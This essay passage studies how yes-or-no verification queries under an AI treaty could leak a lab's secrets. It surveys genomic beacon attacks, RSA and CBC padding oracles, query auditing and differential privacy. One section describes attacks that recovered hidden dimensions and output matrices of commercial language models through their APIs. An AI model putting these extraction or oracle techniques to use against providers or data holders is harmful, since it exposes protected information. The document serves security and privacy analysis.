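The two teams measured different things. Raisaro and colleagues tracked whether people still had enough budget for questions about variants found on at least 1 chromosome in 1,000. The Portuguese simulation included much rarer variants, which can use up a person's whole budget in one question. For a dataset of 2,504 people and p at 0.1, the formula puts the threshold for this at about 1 chromosome in 48,000. The simulation also stopped counting as soon as one person dropped out. For a small collection, the Portuguese figures seem the better guide to how much a careful budget limits questioning.

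Collusion remains a problem. If p were 0.5, a single user could never reduce the chance of coincidence below 50 per cent, but five users could combine their evidence and reduce it to 3 per cent. They would need to know p so that each could stop before the beacon began to give false answers. The Portuguese team therefore keeps p secret, so a colluder who gets a no cannot tell whether the target is absent or the budget has run out.

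### Rebuilding genomes from the answers

All these attacks start with the target's genome. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (Saleem, Cicek and Sav, 2025) removes that requirement. The attacker knows only how many people are in the beacon and public statistics on how common each variant is and which variants tend to occur together. The attacker asks about 1,000 variants, assigns them to the people at random in the right proportions, and then repeatedly adjusts the assignment until it matches the expected frequencies and known correlations.

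The F1-score combines the share of assigned variants that were right with the share of real variants that the attack found. For 50 people, the attack scored 70 per cent when the beacon also reported the frequency of each variant, compared with 45 per cent for random assignment in the right proportions. When the beacon answered only yes or no, the attack scored 53.4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for random assignment. Its score dropped to 32 per cent when the attacker used frequencies from the wrong population. Yes-or-no answers alone therefore allowed only a rough reconstruction of these genomes, and a worse one if the attacker's background knowledge was poor.

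Imperfectly rebuilt genomes may still be useful to an attacker. Saleem and colleagues used the genomes they had rebuilt from the beacon that reported frequencies to look for the same people in a second beacon. They found 41 of the 50, with at most 21 queries per person and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The attacker would still have to work out which rebuilt genome belonged to whom, for instance by predicting eye and hair colour from it.

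The per-person budget might not prevent this kind of attack, because it measures only evidence of membership. In a beacon of 50 people, a yes about a variant on 5 per cent of chromosomes subtracts about 0.006 from each carrier's allowance of 2.3. Only about one person in ten carries such a variant, so an attacker could ask about roughly 4,000 of them before a typical person's allowance ran out, and a reconstruction needs only 1,000. This is an estimate from the formula that nobody seems to have tested, but it suggests that a budget for one secret gives little protection to another.

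Saleem and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that compared a beacon's answers before and after a known person joined. Each answer that changed from no to yes pointed to a genetic variant that person carried. Similarly, a verifier who repeated a compliance query would learn when a lab started a new project.

### Decrypting messages from format errors

Web browsers used to send a server the secret for a new connection by encrypting it with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt with the server's public key but only the server decrypt. Before encrypting the secret, the browser put it into a standard format that started with two fixed bytes. The server decrypted the message, checked the format, and returned an error if it was wrong, so anyone who sent a message could learn one bit about the decrypted text.

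Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) shows how to decrypt an intercepted message using only yes-or-no answers. The attack relies on the fact that anyone can multiply an RSA-encrypted message by a number of their choice without decrypting it.

1. The attacker multiplies the intercepted message by many different numbers and sends each result to the server.
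2. Most products have the wrong format. When the server accepts one, the attacker knows that this product lies in a narrow range, because its first two bytes are fixed.
3. Dividing by the multiplier turns that range into a set of possible ranges for the original message. A further acceptance usually leaves only one.
4. From then on, the attacker chooses multipliers so that each acceptance halves the remaining range, until a single value is left.

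Bleichenbacher estimated that this takes about a million queries (2²⁰) for a 1,024-bit key. The attacker uses nearly all of them at the start, trying random products until three have the right format. In the worst case he considered, about one product in 364,000 does, so finding three takes about 1.1 million queries. The thousand or so halvings that follow take only about 11,000 more. Later researchers cut the total to a few thousand, and a similar attack on the format's replacement needed only about a thousand. That is close to the minimum, because each answer gives at most one bit and the message is about a thousand bits long.

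Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) found the same weakness in a different kind of encryption, which splits a message into blocks of, say, eight bytes. The sender fills up the last block with padding bytes, each set to the number of bytes added. If the receiver reports bad padding, an attacker can put a made-up block in front of an intercepted one and vary the made-up block's last byte until the receiver accepts the padding. That reveals the last byte of the intercepted block, and the attacker then moves on to the byte before it.

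Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128 attempts on average, so a block of eight takes about 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would mean searching 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. The format check lets the attacker test each byte separately, so the attempts for different bytes add up instead of multiplying. Any query that tests a small part of a secret on its own lets an attacker do the same.

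Vaudenay noticed that some systems were much harder to attack because they stopped after an error. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, closed the session at the first badly formatted message, which he compared to a bomb that goes off at a wrong guess. The attacker gets one try, with a 1 in 256 chance of learning a byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of learning two. The version for mobile phones was fully exposed to the attack because it sent a warning and carried on. It did this because starting a new session was demanding for the phones of the time. Vaudenay proposed checking that a message is authentic before checking its format, so that a forged message never reaches the format check, which leaks information.

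Withholding the reply does not always stop the leak. In IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic between networks, the receiver drops a bad message and records the error in a log. Vaudenay thought an attacker could still learn the yes-or-no answer from the lack of a reply, or from what the person reading the log does next.

The flaw that Bleichenbacher found has returned several times, even though programmers have known about it for decades. In 2018 researchers found it in products from several vendors, where servers leaked the one-bit answer through dropped connections, timeouts and duplicate alerts instead of a clear error message. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with the private key of facebook.com's certificate. A researcher at the software company Red Hat later reported a version based on timing, according to iTnews Asia's *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's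 timing oracle attack*.

### Inferring a model's design from its replies

Attacks on AI models are the closest in subject to a treaty, but they are weaker evidence about yes-or-no answers. In 2018 Seong Joon Oh and colleagues trained thousands of small networks of known design to recognise handwritten digits. They trained another model to predict a network's design from its replies to a set of images. It predicted attributes such as the type of activation function (the simple operation that a network applies between layers) far better than chance. Accuracy fell sharply when the networks returned only the most likely digit instead of a probability for each of the ten.

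In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked commercial language models. To choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a large final matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Companies often keep the length of the list, called the hidden dimension, secret. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. By collecting many sets of scores and counting those independent ways, the team found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. The team also recovered the whole final matrix of each model for less than $20.

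Their main attack used numerical probabilities, each of which gives as much information as many yes-or-no answers. They also worked out a slower version that doesn't need probabilities. OpenAI's service let users raise the score of a chosen token, so the attacker could raise it until the model chose that token. Each reply shows only whether the model chose the token, but the attacker can still find its original score with the same halving search that would reveal a parameter count.

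### How far a treaty verifier resembles these attackers

After the 2015 paper, GA4GH pointed out in *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* that the attack works only if the asker already has genetic data from the target or a close relative. A treaty verifier may well have the equivalent. It can list every published technique, and it may also have a stolen document or a former employee's memories. The question "Does any record in this archive use technique X?" has the same form as a beacon query. The fewer labs use X, the more the verifier learns from a yes, and it learns nothing if every lab uses X.

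Suppose five unusual techniques together mark one research direction, and each appears in 20 per cent of comparable labs' archives. If the techniques were independent, about one in 3,125 labs working on something else would use all five. In practice, labs often use techniques together, so finding all five would be weaker evidence than this figure suggests. The verifier would also have to guess how common each technique is, but the beacon attack still worked with frequencies from the wrong continent.

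A larger genetic beacon protects each person in it better. In a collection of 100,000 people, somebody else probably carries the variant, so a yes reveals little about any one member. A larger archive doesn't protect a lab in this way, because all the records belong to the lab and a yes about any of them reveals something about it.

The lab's newest ideas are safer because a verifier with a list of known techniques cannot ask about one that nobody outside the lab has thought of. Even the reconstruction attack worked only with variants that geneticists had already catalogued. Scher's proposed review for novel methods would cover part of what such a list misses, since its questions would be about novelty itself.

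The format attacks depended on the freedom to make up inputs, which a treaty can take away. In Cankaya's scheme the verifier can challenge only records that the prover has already hashed, so it couldn't multiply or splice them as Bleichenbacher and Vaudenay did with messages. It could still vary the question. Beacons show how little variation an attack needs, because they offered only one question, in which the user could change only the genetic variant. A treaty that permits "Does this log include X?" for any log and any X also lists only one question, but it puts almost no limit on what the verifier can ask about.

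The rate of questioning limits some attacks but not others. At 1,000 checks a month, Bleichenbacher's million queries would take 87 years. Vaudenay's 1,024 queries would take about a month, and the 21 queries that found people in the second beacon would fit into one of Rowstron's 40-question sessions.

A verifier is also easier to hold to account than an anonymous web user. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (2019) recommends usage quotas, secured access and terms of use that forbid re-identification. A treaty could include all of these, and it would cover only a few governments, which could not open extra accounts. But those governments may be allies. The Portuguese beacon checks its users' identities, yet a handful of them could still work together, and it relies on a secret limit to stop them. Treaty negotiators would probably have to agree on any such limit,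 so the verifier's side would know it.

The beacon defences are also hard to copy because they work by giving false answers, and the winning defence of 2016 got more than one answer in nine wrong. A researcher who gets a false no misses a useful dataset but can look elsewhere. In a treaty, a false pass hides a violation and a false fail accuses an innocent lab. A prover that must answer truthfully would need to protect itself by declining to answer some questions.

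## Can the prover keep track of past answers and refuse the revealing question?

Query auditing means checking each new question against the answers so far and refusing it if the combination would disclose a secret. The idea comes from statistical databases. In the 1970s computer scientists were looking for ways to let researchers ask for totals and averages without learning anything about one person. In a treaty, the prover could put a program between the verifier and the records. This program, the auditor, would keep the transcript and decide for each question whether to give the true answer or refuse. (It judges the questions, unlike Rowstron's AI auditor, which answers them.)

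### Limits on size and overlap

The simplest rule is to refuse any question about too few people. For example, a database might give the total salary of a group only if the group has at least 100 members. But a user can get around this rule by asking for the total salary of 101 people, then for the total for the same group without one person. The difference is that person's salary.

In 1979 David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton analysed a second limit, on how many people two groups may share. Suppose each total covers k people, any two groups share at most r, and the user knows no salaries beforehand. They proved that the user then needs at least (2k − 1)/r totals to work out anyone's salary. With groups of 100 that share at most one person, the user needs at least 199 totals, so the database is safe if it stops after 198 answers. However, the limit allows few questions about large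 groups. In a database of 1,000 people, if two groups of 500 share no one, any third group of 500 must share at least 250 people with one of them.

In the same year Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a size limit alone protects almost nothing. Their attack uses a tracker, a large group that the user combines with the small one of interest. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 experiment logs and answers "how many" questions only about groups of 100 to 900 logs. The verifier wants to know whether the log of one particular run in March uses technique T. It asks how many logs either are even-numbered or are the March log and use T, and then asks the same about odd-numbered logs. Both groups contain about 500 logs, so the archive answers. The two questions together count every log once, and they count the March log a second time if it uses T:

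count(March log uses T) = first answer + second answer − 1,000

If the answers are 501 and 500, the March log uses T. A verifier that may ask only yes-or-no questions can learn the same thing. If it knows that the March log is number 417, it can ask whether the number of even-numbered logs, plus one if log 417 uses T, is more than 500. The question refers to half the archive, but there are exactly 500 even-numbered logs, so the answer is yes only if log 417 uses T.

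In *The future of statistical disclosure control*, written for a British government review of privacy methods, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) report that it takes few resources to build a tracker for any group of records. They add that refusing questions requires the database to keep track of all earlier queries, which takes a lot of computation, and that users who collude can get around the limits. A treaty prover would have the same collusion problem whenever several verifiers pool their answers.

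### Working out what the answers imply

A better auditor checks what all the answers imply together, however the questions are worded. It considers every archive that fits the transcript. If log 417 uses T in all of them, the verifier knows that it does. Rewording a question makes no difference, because two questions with the same meaning rule out the same archives. But if each of 1,000 logs may or may not use T, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible archives, far too many to list.

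For totals of ordinary numbers such as salaries, the auditor doesn't have to list every archive that fits the answers. Each total is a linear equation, and a computer can quickly check whether a set of equations fixes any of the unknowns. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan showed in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that this method fails when each person's secret is a yes or a no and the database reports how many people in a group have a yes. Deciding whether the answers settle anyone's value is then coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If a value is still open, a computer can quickly confirm this when given two archives that fit every answer but disagree on that value. If the value is settled, there is generally no such short proof, and the auditor may have to search an enormous number of archives.

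Kleinberg and colleagues did find a fast method for questions about consecutive stretches of a single ordering, so a treaty that let the verifier count logs only by date would be easy to audit. The problem becomes hard again with two orderings, for example if the verifier could choose a range of dates and a range of cluster sizes in the same question. The researchers also proposed an approximate method that always protects the secrets but sometimes refuses questions it could safely answer.

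For some yes-or-no questions, an auditor can easily tell when the verifier has become certain about a project, even in a huge archive. One example is "Does any of these projects use T?" A no clears every project in the group. A yes means that at least one of the projects not yet cleared uses T, and the verifier can name it only when one candidate is left. A computer can keep lists of the remaining candidates for millions of records. But a verifier that is 95 per cent sure has learned nearly as much, and to detect that, the auditor has to count how many possible archives fit the answers, which is a hard problem even for these simple questions.

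### When a refusal gives the secret away

In his university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov separates offline auditing, which looks for disclosures after the fact, from online auditing, which decides about each question as it arrives. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim pointed out in 2005 that an online auditor can't simply add the true answer to the transcript, run an offline audit, and refuse if it finds a disclosure, because the refusals themselves disclose secrets.

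Suppose a lab has three projects, A, B and C, and wants to hide which of them use technique T. It doesn't mind if the verifier learns that a particular project does not use T. The verifier asks whether any of the three projects uses T, and the answer is yes. This rules out only one of the eight possible combinations, the one in which no project uses T.

Then the verifier asks, "Does A or B use T?" If the true answer is yes, six combinations remain and no single project is certain to use T, so the auditor answers. If the true answer is no, C must be the only project using T, so the auditor refuses. Because it refuses only in this case, a verifier that knows how the auditor works can conclude that C uses T and A and B do not, which is exactly what it would have learned from a no.

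A user can repeat this trick across a whole database. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014), the journal version of their work, considers a database that reports only the highest value in a group. Suppose the values are salaries, all different. The user divides the people into groups of four and asks for the highest salary in each group, then for the highest among its first three members. If the fourth person earns the most, which happens in one group out of four, a true answer would expose that person's salary, so the database refuses, and the refusal exposes it anyway. Otherwise the user asks about the first two members, and one time in three a refusal exposes the third person's salary. Refusals therefore expose one exact salary in half of the groups, or an eighth of all the salaries in the database.

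### Refusing without looking at the answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the transcript and the new question, both of which the verifier also has. It refuses if any archive that fits the transcript would produce a revealing answer, and it looks at the real records only after deciding to answer. The verifier could run the same program and predict each refusal, so a refusal carries zero bits of information.

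In the example, the auditor refuses to answer "Does A or B?" whatever the truth is, because the answer could be no, which would expose C. If the combinations were equally likely at the start, C has a four in seven chance of using T both before and after the refusal.

The auditor also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. Six of the seven combinations left after the first answer would have given a harmless yes to the second question, so if all seven are equally likely, 86 per cent of these refusals are unnecessary. If each project had only a 10 per cent chance of using T to begin with, the figure would be 70 per cent. The auditor also has to refuse questions about the other two pairs and about A, B or C alone. It can still answer "Does A, D or E use T?", because a no would leave both B and C as candidates.

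The number of refusals depends on what the lab wants to hide. If the lab also wanted to hide that a project does not use T, the auditor would have had to refuse the first question, because a no would have revealed that none of the three projects uses T. For the same reason, the auditor would have to refuse all questions of this type.

Refusals can be much rarer when the questions ask for totals. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor can answer most such questions if the database is large. A total over hundreds of people reveals very little about any one of them, and it takes many overlapping totals to isolate a person. Compliance queries don't usually have this advantage, because many concern a single training run or experiment log, and one answer is enough to reveal information about it.

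Researchers are still trying to reduce how much the data owner must withhold. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes a related framework that aims to give the fullest answers possible without breaking the confidentiality rules. The 2024 work expands the kinds of rules the data owner can write.

### Tracking what the verifier believes

An auditor that only prevents certainty would let the verifier become 99 per cent sure of the secret. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) expands a system, first published in 2011, that sets a limit below certainty. A program answers questions for the data's owner and keeps a probability distribution for each questioner, estimating what that questioner believes about the secret. It updates the estimate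 after every answer and refuses a question if any possible answer could raise the questioner's chance of guessing the secret above a threshold.

In their example, Bob doesn't want an advertiser to have more than a 20 per cent chance of guessing his birthday. The program starts by assuming that the advertiser considers all 365 days equally likely.

1. On day 260 of the year, the advertiser asks whether Bob's birthday falls within the next seven days. A yes would leave seven possible days, a 14 per cent chance of a correct guess, and a no would leave 358. Both are below the threshold, so the program answers. The answer is no.
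2. The next day, the advertiser asks the same question again. The new seven-day window contains only one day that the first answer didn't rule out, day 267. A yes would therefore give away Bob's birthday.
3. The program refuses, even though Bob was born on day 270 and the true answer is a harmless no. If it refused only people born on day 267, the refusal would tell the advertiser their birthday.

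The owner can set different thresholds for different combinations of facts. For example, Bob allows only a 5 per cent chance of guessing both his birthday and his birth year. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) proposes a similar rule for databases, in which the owner names a fact, a set of users and the highest probability those users may assign to it. A lab could, for example, require that the verifier's belief that it uses latent reasoning stay below 50 per cent.

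A simpler version tracks which secrets are still possible and ignores how likely each one is. In *Anosy*, Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022) built such a tool for programs that answer yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as a user's position on a map. The owner might require that more than 100 positions always remain possible. Suppose a service asks whether the user is within 100 units of one point, then asks the same about a second point 200 units from the first. Two yeses would leave only the position halfway between the points, so the tool refuses the second question.

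The same rule would have stopped the halving search for a parameter count, which started from a range of 10⁹ to 10¹³. If the prover required the remaining range to span at least a factor of ten, the auditor would answer at most three questions about thresholds inside the range. Any further threshold would leave a range narrower than a factor of ten.

Exact tracking takes too much computation for complicated secrets, so Guria and colleagues approximate. In the map example, the positions within 100 units of a point form a diamond containing 20,201 positions. Their tool replaces the diamond with a rectangle inside it that contains 6,837. This is safe because the tool overestimates what the questioner knows, but it leads to earlier refusals. In one test, the tool allowed at most 7 questions in a row before the policy stopped it. With several rectangles, which fit the diamond more closely, it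 allowed up to 14.

All these systems depend on a guess about what the questioner knows at the start. Mardziel and colleagues suggest basing the guess on public statistics, such as the ages of Facebook's users. That is reasonable for an advertiser, but a foreign government may know more than public statistics show because it has spies.

Suppose the prover thinks the verifier considers 64 research directions equally likely, and sets the threshold at 20 per cent. The auditor will answer three halving questions, which leave eight directions and a 12.5 per cent chance of a correct guess. It will refuse a fourth, which would leave four directions and a 25 per cent chance. But suppose a former employee has already told the verifier that the direction is one of a particular eight. The verifier can choose its three questions so that each also halves those eight. After the third answer it knows the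 direction, while the auditor still calculates a 12.5 per cent chance of a correct guess.

The prover could assume that the verifier knows more, but the auditor would then refuse more questions, and if the assumption is wrong, most of those extra refusals would be unnecessary. The prover can't find out by asking the verifier, which has every reason to hide what its spies have found. Mardziel and colleagues reply that any security policy relies on some assumption about the adversary, and that they at least state theirs. That is true, but a poor estimate of a rival state's knowledge would do a lab more harm than a poor estimate of an advertiser's would do Bob.

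### What a refusal means under a treaty

Bob's advertiser loses a sales opportunity when the program refuses, but a treaty verifier who gets a refusal still has to decide whether the other side is cheating. If the prover may refuse freely, an honest lab will refuse questions to protect its design, a cheating lab will refuse them to hide a violation, and the verifier can't easily tell the two apart.

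Suppose the verifier thinks that there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab is cheating. It expects a cheat to refuse an awkward question half the time and an honest lab to refuse it one time in 20. These figures are invented, but they show what happens. After a refusal, the chance that the lab is cheating rises to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 34%

An honest lab would come under serious suspicion for protecting a secret the treaty allows it to keep, so it might answer questions it should refuse.

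The treaty could use simulatable auditing to keep refusals from revealing whether the lab cheated. It would include the refusal rule as a program that both sides run on the shared transcript before each question goes to the records. Given the same transcript, the program would order the same refusal for an honest lab as for a cheating one, so a refusal leaves the verifier's estimate at 5 per cent. If the prover refuses when the program requires an answer, that is itself a breach, much as a missing record is an outright failure in Cankaya's scheme. The computing systems in his auditing environment could also run the program and compare results.

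Under this rule, a refusal is no longer suspicious, but a violator can still use refusals to avoid being identified. Suppose the treaty bans technique T, and the lab with projects A, B and C has answered yes to the first question. The verifier now knows that a project has broken the ban, but the auditor refuses every question that would show which one. To avoid this, the rule must not protect any fact that the treaty entitles the verifier to know.

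A rule for what the prover may protect is easy to write when a check concerns a banned technique, but harder when it touches a legitimate secret. When a verifier asks whether a training run used only approved methods, a fail may reveal that the lab has invented a new method, which could be harmless. If the rule protects the existence of new methods, a simulatable auditor has to refuse this check for every run, because a fail is always possible. Negotiators would have to decide, for each such check, whether it takes priority over the secret. I think it usually should, since a verifier that gets only refusals has no reason to stay in the treaty.

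A predictable rule also lets a violator plan. Suppose the treaty limit is 300 billion parameters, and the auditor must again keep the lab's possible parameter range at least a factor of ten wide. If the verifier asks about other thresholds first and learns that the model has between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, the auditor will refuse a question about 300 billion. A lab that predicts this can safely exceed the limit. If the verifier asks about 300 billion first, the auditor will answer, because either answer leaves a range wider than a factor of ten.

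The verifier can also run the rule, so it can ask its most important questions first. This is harder for a coalition. If its members share one transcript, a careless question from one government can lead the prover to refuse a compliance question that another needed to ask.

Both sides would also have to agree on a starting estimate of how much the verifier knows. The verifier would want a low estimate, because the auditor would then answer more questions, and the prover would want a high one. If the prover adjusted the estimate to suit its real secrets, it might reveal some of them, for instance by insisting that the verifier already suspects a particular research direction. An estimate based on published papers and public lists of techniques would avoid that, but it would leave out whatever the verifier's spies have found.

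The two copies of the program must always reach the same decision. Where an exact calculation would take too long, the treaty has to specify the approximation so that both sides make the same errors. The treaty could require the auditor to refuse any question it can't decide within a fixed number of computing steps. A limit in seconds would be worse, because a faster computer might finish a calculation that a slower one abandons, and the two sides would then disagree about whether the prover had to answer.

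The auditor would also refuse more often over time. As long as the records stay the same, the set of possible archives that fit the transcript can only shrink, so a question that the auditor refuses today will not become safe later. The auditor can answer new questions about new records, but a verifier that returns to an old project after several years of questioning may find that the auditor refuses almost all of its remaining questions.

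## Can deliberately noisy answers keep the total leakage within a fixed budget?

An auditor that refuses questions will eventually refuse almost everything about an old project. A prover could instead answer every question but add a random error to each answer, so that no answer reveals anything certain about a single record. The protection depends on the size of the errors, and small ones protect almost nothing.

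### Small errors do not protect an archive

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a database as a string of n secret bits, one per record. Each question selects a group of records, and the database returns the number of ones in it, plus or minus some error. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker with an ordinary computer can rebuild nearly the whole string from a manageable number of questions.

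Suppose an archive holds 10,000 experiment logs, some of which use technique T. The attacker asks how many logs use T in each of many random halves of the archive, then looks for a list of 10,000 yeses and noes that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about 1,000 logs will typically give a count that is off by about 16 for a random half. If the archive's answers are accurate to within 5, such a list will soon conflict with one of them, so any list that fits them all must be nearly right. The errors have to be on the order of 100, the square root of 10,000, to defeat the attack.

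*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

In August 2026, Opoku and Banahene tested a modern version of the attack in *AuditLock*. Statistical offices sometimes keep a protected sample of records and let outsiders check results against it. The attacker knows which records are in the sample but not the yes-or-no label on each. The office releases only averages, and the attacker chooses questions in which each record counts with a random plus or minus sign.

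With 400 records, a simple method recovered every label once the attacker had 400 averages. A better method, which uses the fact that each label must lie within a known range, needed only about 240. Rounding the averages to steps of 0.015, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised this to about 280. Rounding to steps of 0.05, or adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.015, prevented complete recovery in at least 19 out of 20 trials, even with 480 averages. But an attacker doesn't need every label. With 200 exact averages, the simple method never recovered the full set but got 84 per cent of the labels right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

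Opoku and Banahene conclude that a custodian must count and cap the questions, and should treat a sample as used up after giving exact answers to about half as many questions as the sample has records. A verifier limited to yes-or-no questions would need about 2,160 of them to learn the 240 averages, because each average has 401 possible values and takes nine threshold questions to determine. An audit that runs hundreds or thousands of checks per period could reach that number.

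### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy tells a prover how much noise is enough. It compares two archives that are identical except for one record. A randomised answering procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of archives x and x′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ O) + δ

When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no output is more than about 10 per cent likelier with a record than without it. When ε is 1, an output can be up to 2.7 times as likely. If a verifier already knows every other record and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this one exists, an answer with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 73 per cent or lower it to no less than 27 per cent. Because ε is defined using natural logarithms, an ε of 1 equals about 1.44 bits.

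*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017), a Harvard tutorial, treats δ as an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole archive. δ has to be tiny, as an example shows. Suppose a procedure tosses a coin and, on heads, publishes in full one record chosen at random from n. Each record has only a 1 in 2n chance of exposure, so the procedure would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n), even though it exposes a record half the time.

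The definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on what the verifier knows beforehand. Its limit on what any one record adds holds for a verifier that knows nothing about the lab and for one that has read the rest of the archive. The auditors that track beliefs failed because they had to guess what a foreign government's spies had already found, and differential privacy removes the need to guess.

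The budget doesn't limit what the verifier can learn about the archive as a whole. Vadhan gives the example of a study linking smoking to lung cancer. A reader who knows you smoke will then think you more likely to get cancer, whether or not you took part in the study. Likewise, a noisy count of 40,000 logs on latent reasoning hides any one log but still reveals the lab's interest in the subject. Protecting a whole project requires a protected unit larger than a single log.

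Randomized response is the oldest way to meet the definition. Stanley Warner proposed it in the 1960s for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each respondent gives a true yes or no with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and a false one otherwise. At ε = 1, 73 per cent of the answers are true. At ε = 0.1, only 52.5 per cent are. No single answer proves much, but a researcher who knows the probability can correct the overall total.

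Counts allow a better method, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues added random noise to the true answer and matched its size to the question's sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. For a plain count, the sensitivity is 1. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, in proportion to

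e^(−|z|/b), with b = sensitivity / ε

Moving this curve sideways by one record changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. If ε is 0.1, then b is 10, and the noise exceeds 30 records in either direction about 5 per cent of the time.

The prover can turn such a noisy count into a yes or no by comparing it with a treaty limit. This uses no more of the leakage budget, because processing an output can't weaken the guarantee unless the processing uses the records again.

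### Adding up the cost of many answers

A verifier could try to remove the noise by repeating a question. If the prover gives nine fresh randomized responses to one question, each with ε = 1, the majority answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. The prover could store its first answer and repeat it, but then the verifier would reword the question. The limit on total leakage therefore has to hold even when the prover doesn't recognise repeats.

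*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this limit to a sum of money that a system's designer divides among its parts. Giving one answer a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. Composition theorems are the rules for calculating how much the answers use in total.

Under basic composition, k answers that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. An answer's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one archive to its probability under the neighbouring archive. These ratios multiply across answers, so the privacy losses add.

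The worst case needs every answer to point the same way. Noise makes this very unlikely, because some answers will suggest that a record is present and others that it is absent, and they partly cancel. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, turned this into the advanced composition theorem. For k answers with parameter ε each, and any small extra failure probability δ′, the total is at most

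ε_total = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of answers. However, there is a small added chance δ′ that the losses exceed the total. Basic composition can support roughly as many accurate counts as an archive has records, while advanced composition can support roughly the square of that number.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gives the exact limit on total leakage, which can be tightened only by knowing more about the answers than their ε and δ. The worst case is a generalised form of randomized response. Vadhan notes that the exact formula is hard to evaluate when ε and δ differ between answers, and many designers still use the 2010 version.

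### A thousand answers on a budget of one

In an illustrative treaty, a verifier will ask 1,000 questions, any of which may depend on the same record. The whole series must satisfy ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

Basic composition allows a privacy loss of 0.001 for each of the 1,000 answers, and advanced composition allows about 0.0058. At 0.0058, the first term of the advanced composition formula is 0.0058 × √(2 × 1,000 × 13.8), or about 0.96, and the second is about 0.03, so the total just fits within the budget of 1. The exact theorem would allow about 0.0075 per answer.

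With a leakage allowance of 0.0058 per answer, a randomized yes or no is true 50.1 per cent of the time. The exact theorem raises this to 50.2 per cent. If the verifier asked all 1,000 questions about one training run, it would expect about 501 true answers and 499 false ones, but chance alone commonly shifts such a tally by 16 either way. The noise therefore protects the prover's secret but leaves the verifier with no useful evidence about the run.

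The answers can be more accurate if no record is used in more than one question. Changing a record then affects only one answer, so each answer can use the full ε of 1 and be true 73 per cent of the time. After asking once about each of 1,000 runs, the verifier could estimate the number of violations to within about 60, but could not tell which runs they were. A single noisy count of violating runs, also with ε = 1, would usually be accurate to within 3.

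So the prover should put noise on counts where it can. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions asks whether the number of logs with some feature exceeds a limit. The Laplace noise on each count has a scale of 1/0.0058, or about 172 records. The noise on all 1,000 counts has a 95 per cent chance of staying within 172 × ln(20,000), or about 1,700 records. The verifier can rely on the answers only when the true count is at least that far from the limit.

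A margin of 1,700 would hardly matter for a rule that computer code may make up at most 5 per cent of a model's training data. In a set of 100 million documents, the limit is 5 million, and 1,700 is about 0.03 per cent of that. The same margin would make the check useless for a limit on large training runs, because a lab may have only a few dozen of them.

### Charging mainly for alarms

Most compliance checks should pass, and a prover can use this to limit leakage. Under the sparse vector technique, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2009, each alarm uses up some of the leakage budget, while one fixed amount covers nearly all the passes. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) describes a correct version, which works as follows for questions of the form "Does this count exceed the limit?"

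1. Before the first question, the prover adds Laplace noise to the limit and keeps the result secret.
2. For each question, it adds fresh noise to the true count.
3. It compares the noisy count with the noisy limit and reports only "below" or "above".
4. After a fixed number of "above" answers, c, it stops.

Comparing an archive with a neighbour that has one log fewer shows why passes use so little of the budget. Every count may be one higher in the larger archive. If its noisy limit were also one higher, every count that stayed below the limit in the smaller archive would stay below it in the larger one too. Laplace noise makes a limit that is one higher almost as likely as the original. This single adjustment uses a fixed part of the budget, whether it covers one "below" answer or a thousand. However, it also makes alarms less likely, so the noise on the counts has to make up for that,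 and its size grows with c.

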